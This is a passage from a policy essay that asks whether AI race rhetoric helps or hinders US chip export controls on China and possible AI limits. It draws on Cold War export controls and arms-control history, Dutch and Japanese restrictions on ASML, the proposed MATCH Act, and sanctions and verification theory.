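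The essay favours smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines, visits to declared civilian data centres and relief from export controls in return for keeping to agreed conditions. The last of these would let Washington trade access to chips for limits. But the offer would have to interest the Chinese government, not only the companies that wanted to buy H200s.

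## Does fear of a rival hold an enforcement coalition together?

Any plan to use chips as leverage over China needs allies to give up sales, and the first claim about race rhetoric is that fear of a rival makes them willing to do so. The United States asked its allies for a similar sacrifice against the Soviet Union for more than forty years, and we can compare the claim with that record.

### Why governments join sanctions

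A government may join sanctions because it fears the target, because the leading state rewards or threatens it, or because an international institution commits it to taking part. The rewards, which political scientists call side payments, are often indirect, such as a concession in another negotiation. Several of these motives are usually present at once.

In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Lisa Martin compared 99 cases of economic sanctions since 1945. Allies cooperated more when the leading state bore heavy costs and when an international institution had called for the sanctions. Martin attributes this to credibility. A government that gives up trade worries that the leading state will lose interest or let its own companies take the orders. A leader that has already sacrificed its own sales is easier to believe. Institutions make it more awkward for governments to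 back out and easier for them to exchange favours.

An enforcement coalition does not always need a shared fear. After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, Britain got the European Community to ban Argentine imports, although Argentina threatened none of the other members. Martin traces this to bargaining inside the Community, where Britain's partners wanted concessions from Britain on other matters. Her statistics are harder to interpret than this case, because leaders probably both accept heavy costs and push their allies hardest in the disputes they care about most.

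Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992) is a history of Western export controls against the Soviet bloc. He distinguishes a strategic embargo, which withholds goods that would directly strengthen a rival's military, from economic warfare, which tries to hold back its whole economy. Western European governments supported a strategic embargo for most of the Cold War but went along with economic warfare only for a few years in the early 1950s. Mastanduno thinks the coalition worked best when Washington kept the list of banned goods short and followed the rules itself.

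Today's chip controls fall between his two categories. American officials cite military uses, but they have also said they want as large a lead as possible in a technology that whole economies will use. An ally could easily accept the military aim and refuse to support the broader one.

### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

In November 1949 the United States and its main European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). It met in Paris, was not based on a treaty and made decisions unanimously. Japan joined in 1952.

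After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, CoCom's members agreed to control a much wider range of goods. Fear had risen, but so had American pressure. The Battle Act, a US law of 1951, threatened to end aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. Historians disagree about which mattered more. Gunnar Adler-Karlsson's *Western Economic Warfare* (1968) emphasises the threat to aid, while Mastanduno gives more weight to the shock of Korea. Presidents kept granting exceptions and never cut off a country's aid under the act, which helps Mastanduno's case.

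Stalin died in March 1953 and the fighting in Korea stopped that July. Winston Churchill's government then pushed for more trade with the East, and in August 1954 CoCom removed about a third of the goods under full embargo. The cuts fit the idea that fear had kept the embargo lists long, but they fit an economic explanation about as well. Western Europe's economy had recovered by then, so it needed less American aid, and it wanted its old eastern markets back.

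The rules for China are better evidence. From 1952 CoCom's members applied stricter limits to China than to the Soviet Union. Britain dropped the extra limits in 1957 over American objections, and most of the other members, including Japan, followed. The United States kept its near-total embargo on China until 1971. American alarm about China had not faded, but allies who wanted the trade did not share it.

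In December 1981, after Poland's communist government declared martial law, President Ronald Reagan barred American companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to European firms that built turbines under American licences. The French government ordered one such subsidiary, Dresser France, to deliver its compressors anyway, and Margaret Thatcher's government ordered British firms to honour their contracts. Reagan dropped the ban in November.

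Fear of Moscow was high at the time. Soviet troops were in Afghanistan, NATO was preparing to deploy new American missiles as agreed in 1979, and Thatcher was as hostile to the Soviet Union as almost any leader in Europe. She and the others still refused to help stop the pipeline, because they wanted the gas and the jobs and did not think stopping it would do much for their security. In the same period they agreed to tighter CoCom controls on computers, which had clearer military uses.

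Reagan had also ended the American grain embargo on the Soviet Union in April 1981, so his administration was telling European turbine makers to give up their Soviet contracts while American farmers sold wheat to the Soviets. Martin thinks this was a large part of why the pressure failed. It is the closest historical parallel to asking ASML to leave China while Nvidia has permission to sell there.

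**Toshiba and Kongsberg.** Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, secretly sold the Soviet Union computer-guided milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms company, supplied the controllers. When the sale became a public scandal in 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol. Toshiba's chairman and president both resigned, Japan lengthened prison sentences for illegal exports, and Norway tightened its export controls. Congress still banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years.

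Japan moved because it sold far more to the United States than to the Soviet Union, and Congress had linked the two. It also helped that nobody could seriously argue that submarine propellers were civilian goods. Rising fear can't explain the timing, since Mikhail Gorbachev was by then negotiating missile cuts with Reagan.

CoCom's members cut their export-control lists heavily after the revolutions of 1989 and closed the committee in March 1994. By then the Soviet bloc had collapsed, Western companies wanted to sell to Russia, and Washington no longer insisted on the old controls.

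| | Allies' fear | Trade at stake | American pressure | What the allies did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1950–53** | High after Korea | Old eastern markets | Threats to aid | Accepted long lists |
| **1954–57** | Falling | Growing as Europe recovered | Resistance to cuts, but less aid to withhold | Shortened the lists and relaxed the rules for China |
| **1982 pipeline** | High | Large contracts and gas supplies | Sanctions on European firms | Refused |
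| **1987–88 Toshiba–Kongsberg** | Falling | Little Soviet trade, but a vast American market | Import bans | Tightened enforcement |
| **1990–94** | Low | New markets in Russia | Little | Cut the lists and disbanded |

No ally kept broad controls for long after it stopped being afraid, so fear may well be necessary for a coalition that has to last decades. Fear was not enough in 1982, when the sacrifice was large and the military benefit doubtful, and in 1987 pressure got results without any new fear. These are only a few episodes, and in most of them the causes are very hard to separate, but they do not support the idea that more alarm reliably produces more cooperation.

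### The Dutch and Japanese controls

The Netherlands began restricting ASML's exports in 2019, before most politicians had heard of large language models. After lobbying by the first Trump administration, it did not renew ASML's licence to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. This cost relatively little because ASML had never delivered one there.

The next, more expensive request covered some of ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, an older generation that prints through a thin layer of water and that Chinese chipmakers already used. Silicon UK's *Dutch Minister Queries Compliance Over US Chinese Export Controls* reported that a Dutch minister warned in January 2023 that the country would not summarily accept new American restrictions. By the end of that month, American, Dutch and Japanese officials had reached a deal. The Dutch part took effect on 1 September 2023,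 in coordination with the United States and Japan, according to *The European front of the war over microchips* (2023) from OSW, a Warsaw think tank.

Liesje Schreinemacher, then trade minister, explained the decision to parliament in March 2023 without naming China. She wanted to keep Dutch technology out of foreign weapons, avoid long-term dependence on other countries and preserve the Dutch lead in chipmaking. These are reasons for what Mastanduno calls a strategic embargo. She didn't argue that whoever wins in AI will dominate everyone else.

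Other accounts put more weight on American pressure. *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*, from IEP@BU, a policy institute at Bocconi University, attributes the decision to pressure that was "too high" and alleges that Washington even brought its support for Ukraine into the negotiations. An allegation this serious would need confirmation from people who were in the talks. CEPA described the Dutch during the negotiations as eager to please their ally but resentful of what they saw as bullying, reluctant to lose the revenue, and afraid that the United States was going too far in isolating China.

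What followed looked much more like pressure than persuasion. Later in 2023 Washington extended its rules to two more ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i. Techzine's *Dutch government to question ASML export restrictions in Brussels* reports that Dutch members of parliament complained that the Americans had changed the rules alone, and that Schreinemacher promised to raise it with the EU. In April 2024, as an American delegation prepared to visit The Hague, Fortune (2024) reported that Washington wanted the Dutch to stop ASML from servicing machines it had already sold to China. That September the Dutch government extended its own licensing to both models, matching the American rules, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post.

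By then ASML already needed American permission to export these machines. Under the new Dutch rule, ASML applied to The Hague instead. A government could want that change because it feared China, but it could also simply want to regain control of its own exports.

Japan has much more reason than the Netherlands to fear China. It lies close to Taiwan, and Chinese ships regularly enter waters around islands that both Japan and China claim. Yet the Japanese and Dutch governments agreed to restrictions in the same month, after the same American campaign, and Japan's minister also denied that the rules targeted any particular country. If fear were the main cause, Japan would probably have acted earlier or with less prompting. Japan did restrict more types of equipment, but its firms also make more types.

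China can also retaliate, which gives a frightened neighbour a reason for caution. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had threatened economic retaliation if Japan tightened its controls further, and that Toyota worried about losing access to critical minerals. Greater dependence on China may make an ally more afraid of Chinese power and also more afraid of opposing it.

### Pax Silica

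In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries important to the AI supply chain. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed its founding declaration. The Netherlands attended but did not sign at the meeting. The United Arab Emirates, Qatar and India joined in early 2026.

Members say they will protect sensitive technology, reduce risky dependencies and invest in one another's supply chains. This provides two of the things Martin found useful, an institution and the prospect of side payments. The declaration is much weaker than CoCom because it doesn't bind anyone to match American export controls and has no common list of banned goods. The rewards are also uncertain. Singapore signed in December 2025, and eleven months later it was among the countries for which Washington began requiring licences for advanced chips.

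### The MATCH Act

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American export-control chief, complained to Congress that other countries were "backfilling", meaning their companies sold China what American companies could not. *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* (Van Gerven, 2025) reported that Kessler threatened to act alone if the Netherlands and Japan did not cooperate.

Congress is now considering a bill that would require him to. Four senators from both parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) on 13 April. The sponsors set out its main provisions in *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, from the Senate Democrats:

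- No one could sell or service "chokepoint" equipment, meaning tools China cannot make for itself, anywhere in China. This includes all DUV immersion machines, even those for older kinds of chip.
- Stricter rules would cover every plant belonging to five Chinese chipmakers, among them Huawei and SMIC.
- Allies would have 150 days to show progress towards matching these controls. After that, the Commerce Department would have to impose them on any foreign tool made with American software, technology or components, although the government could waive the deadline for reasons of national security.

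The last provision would apply to ASML, whose machines contain American parts. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. Estimates of China's share of the company's revenue range from about a fifth to nearly a third.

The sponsors cite both competition over AI and fairness to American toolmakers to justify the bill. Senator Pete Ricketts complained that American rules are already stricter than those of close allies, which "puts American companies last". Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, endorsed the bill as a way to "win the AI race against China" and to "hold our allies' feet to the fire".

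In June 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington to raise objections to the planned US export restrictions with Howard Lutnick and members of Congress (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*). It was the second visit by Dutch ministers in a short period, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). Despite the objections, lawmakers had moved by July to put three export-control measures into the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

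The Dutch became blunter in November. The foreign ministry told Politico that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the bill went "far, far too far" and might leave ASML unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). "We will not simply be told what to do," he added in the same debate (translated in Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). If Congress passed the bill anyway, he would ask the administration not to enforce it.

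Other Europeans have backed him. According to IEP@BU, the Dutch could expect little help in 2023 because the largest EU countries cared more about protecting their car industries from American subsidies. This time Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" beside President Emmanuel Macron in Paris, and The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) described the Netherlands and France as joining forces. In early December the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should consult each other to agree on export restrictions, not impose them unilaterally.

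The bill's prospects changed twice in a week. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip bills that committee members wanted in the defence package, according to Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). On 8 December IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until next year, though he still expected Congress to keep restricting China's access to chip technology. Sjoerdsma was on his way to Washington again, and a delay would give the Dutch time and perhaps a narrower bill.

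### Why the Dutch are refusing

The Dutch may not share Washington's fear of Chinese AI. They may share it but think the bill treats them unfairly. Or they may have stopped believing the warnings because the United States has itself been selling chips to China.

Dutch ministers do worry about Chinese espionage and weapons. The Dutch intelligence service has called China the greatest threat to the country's economic security, and successive governments have tightened the rules on ASML. But Peter Wennink, recently retired as ASML's chief executive, said in 2024 that ideology was driving the dispute more than facts. In a 2023 poll by the European Council on Foreign Relations, Europeans most often described China as a "necessary partner". Dutch ministers show little sign of believing the forecast of lasting dominance, which could justify giving up the whole Chinese market.

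The complaint about unfairness is easier to document, because the Dutch keep making it. Sjoerdsma objects to the disadvantage for Europe and to the United States deciding for the Netherlands. In CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, Benson and Linafelter note that China provided 27 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025 and the United States roughly 16 percent. They expect China to retaliate, as it did after the Dutch government, partly because of American pressure, took control of the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025. China's measures against the company caused shortages that stopped Honda factories in Mexico.

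Washington has meanwhile lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier controls. It has also imposed steep tariffs on Europe and, in Benson and Linafelter's words, made "recurring threats to invade a NATO ally". A government could be quite afraid of Chinese AI and still refuse a costly request from an ally that had treated it this way.

American chip sales give allies another reason to doubt the message. Scissors and Wong (2026) make the domestic version of this argument in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, writing that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China. It is hard to tell ASML that a machine for making older kinds of chip is too dangerous to sell to China when Nvidia has had permission to sell the H200 there. American toolmakers also still sell to China, and one of the bill's supporters notes that chipmaking equipment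 remains the third-largest American export to the country.

The chip sales probably weakened the American case without being the main reason the Dutch rejected it. The argument about credibility is a good one, and Martin's work suggests it should matter, but Dutch resistance began before the sales. Schreinemacher was resisting in January 2023, and her parliament was protesting later that year, when Washington was tightening its controls on chips. The Dutch also became angrier in late November 2026, after the Commerce Department had restricted overseas data centres and Nvidia had stopped its Hopper shipments.

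Unfairness, combined with real disbelief in the most alarming forecasts, fits the evidence best so far. But a government with no fear of China would also complain about fairness, because that is more polite than telling an ally its fears are exaggerated.

Better evidence would come from changing one thing at a time:

- Suppose Washington offered to share ASML's losses, applied the same rules to American toolmakers and dropped the 150-day threat. If the Dutch then accepted the controls, cost and fairness were the obstacle. If they still refused, they probably did not see enough danger to justify them.
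- Suppose instead that Washington stopped all sales of advanced chips to China for a year and offered allies nothing new. A softer Dutch position would suggest that the chip sales had been the problem.
- Cabinet papers and intelligence assessments from 2023 would show what ministers believed before they had to defend a decision in public. These may stay secret for decades.

A cruder test is to compare the rhetoric with allies' behaviour over time. American race talk was at least as loud in 2025, the year of the AI Action Plan, as it had been in 2023. If such talk moved allies, they should have become more cooperative. Instead, Kessler was complaining about them by June 2025, and by the end of 2026 they were organising against Congress. The rhetoric may still have had a real effect that tariffs and threats over territory cancelled out, but this record suggests that any effect was too small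 to outweigh an ordinary quarrel between allies.

### What a coalition held by threats means for the claim

If the MATCH Act passes and ASML stops selling to China, the coalition will be stronger on paper than ever before. It would be a slight overstatement, for two reasons, to say that the race narrative had failed and that coercion had produced this result.

Governments sometimes want allies to pressure them. Benson and Linafelter describe the earlier Dutch and Japanese steps as often discreet, partly a response to American pressure and partly an effort to limit Chinese retaliation. A minister who privately favours a restriction can tell Beijing that Washington left no choice. To outsiders, this looks the same as giving in. The United States also used the Battle Act to threaten allies in the early 1950s, when most of them plainly feared the Soviet Union.

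The race narrative may also help hold the coalition together by persuading American senators. Senators who believe that China could win the AI race are more willing to threaten the Dutch, who may then comply when warnings about China had not persuaded them. Advocates of export controls usually claim instead that the allies themselves fear China. Allies with that fear will look for gaps in the rules and close them, whereas allies who restrict exports because they fear Congress have every reason to leave the gaps alone, and their companies have a reason to replace American parts.

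How well threats work depends on how much the ally needs the United States. In 1982 European governments ordered their companies to defy Washington, and Reagan backed down within five months. ASML would find defiance much harder, because its most advanced machines rely on light sources that its subsidiary builds in San Diego. Sjoerdsma has said only that he would ask the administration not to enforce the law. The EU has stronger options, including a 2023 law that lets it retaliate against economic coercion by other countries. If European governments used that law over ASML, the United States would again face resistance from allied governments, as it did over the pipeline.

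## Have rivals who feared each other agreed to limits?

The United States and the Soviet Union threatened each other with nuclear weapons for four decades and still signed several agreements to limit them. This history challenges the second claim about race rhetoric, that fear makes it impossible for Washington to find terms Beijing will accept. Washington still needs such terms, however it holds its coalition together.

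### Why rivals impose sanctions and refuse to give in

*The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner, 1999) presents a theory of economic sanctions that comes close to predicting both effects of race rhetoric. It begins with the puzzle of why mild pressure on a friend achieved more than enormous pressure on an enemy. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, United Nations sanctions cost Iraq roughly half its pre-war national product, but Saddam Hussein gave up no territory. A year later, the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel to stop it building new settlements in the occupied territories. One Israeli prime minister refused and lost the next election, and his successor agreed.

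Drezner explains this by conflict expectations, the extent to which two states expect future disputes and so fear that a concession today will weaken them later. A state that expects more conflict is readier to impose sanctions because it values its rival's losses. A target that expects more conflict is also less willing to give in, because its rival may use the concession against it in the next dispute.

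As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose sanctions would make the target lose 10. Each state counts a loss of 1 by the other as a gain of k for itself, and a gain of 1 by the other as a loss of k. The value of k is 0.1 between allies and 0.5 between rivals.

- Imposing sanctions is worth 10k to the sender, minus what they cost it.
- A concession of size x costs the target x + kx, because it loses x and the other side gains x.
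- Enduring the sanctions costs the target 10, minus k times the sender's cost.

| | Allies (k = 0.1) | Rivals (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Sanctions cost the sender 0.5** | Sender acts, and the target concedes up to 9.0 | Sender acts, and the target concedes up to 6.5 |
| **Sanctions cost the sender 4** | Sender does not act | Sender acts, and the target concedes up to 5.3 |

This is the pattern Drezner predicts. Rivals use sanctions even when these are expensive, and get less for them.

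The theory supports the two claims about race rhetoric less than it first seems to. Its first half is about the state that leads the sanctions, so it can explain why the United States restricts chips, but it explains the Netherlands' cooperation only if Dutch ministers themselves expect conflict with China.

Its second half is about concessions that one side extracts from the other, whereas agreed limits bind both. In the example, a rival that gives up 1 alone counts this as a loss of 1.5. If both give up 1, each takes some comfort from the other's loss and counts its own as only 0.5. Rivals should therefore accept equal limits much more easily than one-sided ones. But an AI freeze would not be equal if it left American companies ahead.

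Drezner also defines economic coercion as pressure on a country to meet "an articulated political demand". The 2022 chip controls came with no such demand, and Beijing could do nothing in particular to get them lifted. His theory applies better to proposals to trade access to chips for limits on AI.

### How good the evidence for the theory is

Drezner tested his theory with statistics and with case studies of Russia's pressure on the 14 other former Soviet republics and of American efforts to stop the two Koreas from building nuclear weapons. Later figures from the economist Gary Hufbauer fit the theory well. In the cases summarised in his *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, sanctions succeeded 46 percent of the time against countries that had been on cordial terms with the sender and 18 percent of the time against antagonists.

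*Economic Sanctions and The Sanctions Paradox* (Hillebrand and Bervoets, 2013) tested the theory against Russia's behaviour in the following decade. The theory was still useful, but it predicted outcomes less accurately than it had for the 1990s, and Russia's sanctions had become much less effective. The paper tentatively suggests that Russia's early successes drove its neighbours to find other trading partners and energy sources. China's investment in its own chips looks like a similar response.

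*Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) presents the most serious statistical challenge. It tested every combination of 18 possible explanations, using 262,143 statistical models, on 842 cases of threatened or imposed sanctions between 1971 and 2000. Whether the two states were allies or long-standing rivals had no systematic effect on success, but high costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution did.

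This result weakens Drezner's case without refuting it. Bapat and colleagues tested each factor separately, whereas his predictions depend on hostility and costs together. They also counted any negotiated settlement as a success, so they could not tell a large concession from a small one. Drezner has pointed out that studies of only imposed sanctions miss many successes, because countries willing to concede often do so once threatened. But Bapat and colleagues included threats, so this objection does not apply to their study.

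Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, tested a different bargaining model and found no support for its predictions. The governments imposing sanctions and the governments facing them seemed to pay very little attention to each other. If that is generally true, it raises a more basic doubt about theories like Drezner's, in which each side calculates the other's next move.

Even if Drezner is entirely right, rivals who fear each other still make concessions, though smaller ones. His theory is a reason to doubt that chip controls will do much to force China to accept limits, but it does not show that the two countries cannot agree on any.

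### What inspectors see

Two governments can fail to reach an agreement even if both want one and neither makes alarming speeches about the other. The reason, according to Coe and Vaynman (2019) in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, is that inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their own country in a war.

An agreement therefore needs a minimum level of openness to deter cheating, and it has a maximum level beyond which the inspected state is no longer safe. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement will work. Coe and Vaynman expect one of three outcomes:

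- If each side can see enough with its own satellites and spies, the two can agree without inspectors.
- If it takes inspectors to see enough, but they would learn little else of military use, the two can agree on inspections.
- If inspectors would learn too much else, there will be no agreement.

In their model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, two states could always reach a deal, however much either stood to gain by cheating. This is because the inspected state could open everything to inspectors at no risk to itself.

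Governments can oppose inspections without a race narrative, and without regarding the other country as an enemy. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed them because some of its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. British ministers were especially worried about what France would find out, because Britain had guaranteed France's security against German attack and inspections would have shown that the guarantee was worth little.

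Iraq shows how suspicion can make the problem worse. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of Saddam's palaces and the office that ran his personal security. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. In the online appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman show that a state in their model may shut inspectors out purely to protect its chances in a war, even when everyone already knows it is arming.

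Race talk could widen the gap between the inspections a government demands and those its rival will accept. The more a government thinks its rival would gain by cheating, the more intrusive the inspections it will demand. The rival will tolerate less intrusion if it expects an attack. But even without race talk, the United States would find it hard to let Chinese inspectors into a data centre that holds military secrets.

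More pessimistic writers doubt that inspections are the main problem. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, ridicules the idea that hostile states would limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more mildly that both sides must be seriously open to a deal before it is worth asking how to enforce one. If hostility makes governments unwilling to accept any deal, the Cold War agreements should have come only after it had faded.

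### The missile gap and the test ban of 1963

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, many Americans concluded that the Soviets were overtaking them in long-range missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960, but the United States was in fact ahead. By September 1961 American intelligence analysts, using the first satellite photographs, had cut their estimate of Soviet long-range launchers to between 10 and 25. Kennedy's administration kept building anyway and went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The mistaken belief that the Soviets were ahead fed the arms race, and critics of AI race rhetoric fear a similar effect.

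The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated despite the scare. In October 1958, a year after Sputnik, they and Britain began talks on a nuclear test ban, and all three suspended their own tests for almost three years while the scare was at its height. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The talks stalled over inspections, because instruments outside the Soviet Union could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and Nikita Khrushchev would allow no more than three.

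The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought Kennedy and Khrushchev close to nuclear war. On 10 June 1963 Kennedy gave a speech asking Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union, and the Soviet press printed it. Negotiators then dropped underground tests from the proposed ban and finished their talks in less than two weeks that July. The foreign ministers of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. It prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each country could detect such tests from outside the others' territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors.

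Kennedy's change of tone fits the idea that hostile rhetoric had been delaying an agreement. But leaving underground tests out of the treaty probably mattered more, since friendlier speeches would not have settled how many inspectors could enter the Soviet Union. The treaty also required little sacrifice. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after it than before, all of them underground.

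The Cuban missile crisis made Kennedy and Khrushchev more afraid of nuclear war, though it probably didn't make them trust each other. Unlike the fear of losing to a rival, the fear of nuclear war gives both sides a reason to agree to limits.

### The agreements of 1972

In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed a freeze on long-range nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union rejected. A few years later, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) succeeded with a similar aim. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites, which by then let each side count the other's missile silos without on-site inspections.

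Soviet tanks delayed these talks more than American speeches did. Johnson was about to announce them in August 1968 when the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, and they began only in November 1969, under Richard Nixon. On 26 May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow:

- The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country defences against long-range missiles at only two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A later protocol cut this to one site.
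- A five-year interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. On land, the United States had 1,054 and the Soviet Union about 1,600.

Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its weapons from them. The agreements fall between limits with no checks and fully verified limits.

Nixon had made his name as an anti-communist. Less than three weeks before the summit, he had ordered the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, but Brezhnev still received him. The two governments remained hostile, but each could now get something it wanted from an agreement without giving up the competition. Washington wanted to stop the growth of the Soviet missile force, and Moscow wanted to stop American missile defences, which used better technology than its own. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), John Maurer argues that Nixon's administration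 used the ABM Treaty to pursue disarmament, stability and advantage over the Soviet Union all at once.

The United States and the Soviet Union competed hardest over what satellites could not detect. The interim agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries went on to fit several, so their warhead totals kept rising through the 1970s.

Western governments kept their CoCom embargo on strategic goods in force throughout, although Washington eased some of its own restrictions and offered the Soviet Union more trade. This is good evidence that a coalition can withhold technology from a rival while its leading member negotiates limits with that rival. But the Soviet Union could build missiles without Western help, and the embargo did not determine how many it had. Chip controls restrict the same resource that an AI agreement would limit, which makes it much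 harder for Beijing to treat the controls and the agreement as separate subjects.

### The collapse of détente

Hostile rhetoric most clearly damaged the next agreement. In November 1974 President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on the outline of a second treaty, SALT II, with equal ceilings on long-range missiles and bombers. Ronald Reagan then challenged Ford for the Republican nomination and attacked détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow. Ford stopped using the word in March 1976, and he left office without a treaty. In November 1976 prominent hawks founded the Committee on the Present Danger to warn that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority.

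Jimmy Carter signed SALT II with Brezhnev on 18 June 1979. Senator Henry Jackson called it appeasement. The treaty was already struggling in the Senate when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December. In January 1980 Carter asked senators to put off their vote, and they never held it.

Coe and Vaynman would say that hawks are hard to satisfy partly because the other side refuses the inspections that would reassure them. They are partly right. In the Iranian revolution of early 1979, the United States lost two listening posts that it used to follow Soviet missile tests, and senators worried about verification as a result. But the Senate had approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 even though it provided for no inspectors. By 1979, senators' view of Soviet intentions had changed more than anything else, partly because of Soviet interventions abroad and partly because of seven years of argument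 at home.

This is the best Cold War evidence for the second claim. Fear of the rival, and politicians' use of that fear, helped to delay SALT II by several years and then to keep the Senate from approving it. Even so, both governments largely kept to the treaty's limits until late 1986, through the most hostile years since the Cuban missile crisis.

### NATO's decision of 1979

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile nuclear missile that could reach Western Europe but not the United States. SALT did not cover missiles of this range. West Germany's chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, warned in 1977 that this left Europe exposed.

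On 12 December 1979 the members of NATO, the Western military alliance, responded by agreeing both to deploy 572 American missiles in five European countries from 1983 and to have the United States offer the Soviet Union talks on limiting missiles of this kind.

Several European governments could not have accepted the missiles without the talks. The Dutch parliament opposed the plan. The Dutch government joined the common decision but refused until November 1985 to commit to hosting its share of 48 missiles. Belgium also hesitated. Reagan had little enthusiasm for arms control when he became president in 1981, but he opened negotiations that November, partly because European leaders needed them to keep voters behind the deployment.

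The talks failed at first. West Germany's parliament approved the missiles on 22 November 1983, after some of the largest protests in the country's history, and the Soviet delegation walked out the next day. The deployment went ahead and the alliance stayed together. European leaders could tell voters that they had tried to negotiate and that the Soviet Union had left the talks.

In 1979 the offer of talks did much to hold the allies together. This contradicts the usual argument about race rhetoric, which is that calmer language and negotiations with the rival would weaken allies' will to resist it. A Dutch trade minister today might likewise find it easier to restrict ASML if Washington offered Beijing terms for lifting the restrictions.

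The parallel is imperfect. Europeans in 1979 had Soviet missiles pointed at them, and without the fear those missiles caused, NATO would have had no deployment to debate. NATO also asked its members to accept weapons, whereas a chip coalition asks its members to give up sales. Talks can reassure voters who are afraid of war, but they do not replace the revenue ASML earns from sales to China.

### The treaty of 1987

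The United States and the Soviet Union opened talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) in 1981. Reagan proposed that both sides give up all their land-based missiles of this type, and the Soviet Union refused. In March 1983 he called it an "evil empire".

Inspections were an obstacle too. Satellites could not track missiles on mobile launchers, which can move at night, so any agreement needed inspectors. The United States proposed letting them go anywhere at any time. Soviet officials believed the real purpose was to learn the strengths and weaknesses of Soviet weapons. American officials eventually realised they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into plants that held secrets about stealth aircraft and radar.

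Negotiations resumed in March 1985, as Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. American negotiators now asked for access to a single Soviet missile factory. They also devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Gorbachev's government concluded that Soviet generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. According to Coe and Vaynman, both sides now thought they could let inspectors in without much danger, although they argued over verification until the last stage of the talks.

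Reagan had used some of the most hostile language of the Cold War, but on 8 December 1987 he and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and inspectors from each country had verified the other's compliance.

Reagan's admirers are partly right that his toughness produced the 1987 treaty, because without American missiles in Europe, Washington would have had nothing to trade for the SS-20s. But when those missiles arrived in 1983, the Soviets walked out of the talks, and the biggest change between then and 1987 was in Moscow. Jane Vaynman's 2026 book on arms control argues that changes of leadership and other domestic upheavals can open the way to agreements between adversaries, according to a summary in New Books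 Network's *Enemies in Agreement*. On that view, uncertainty about where the Soviet Union was heading helped open the way to the treaty.

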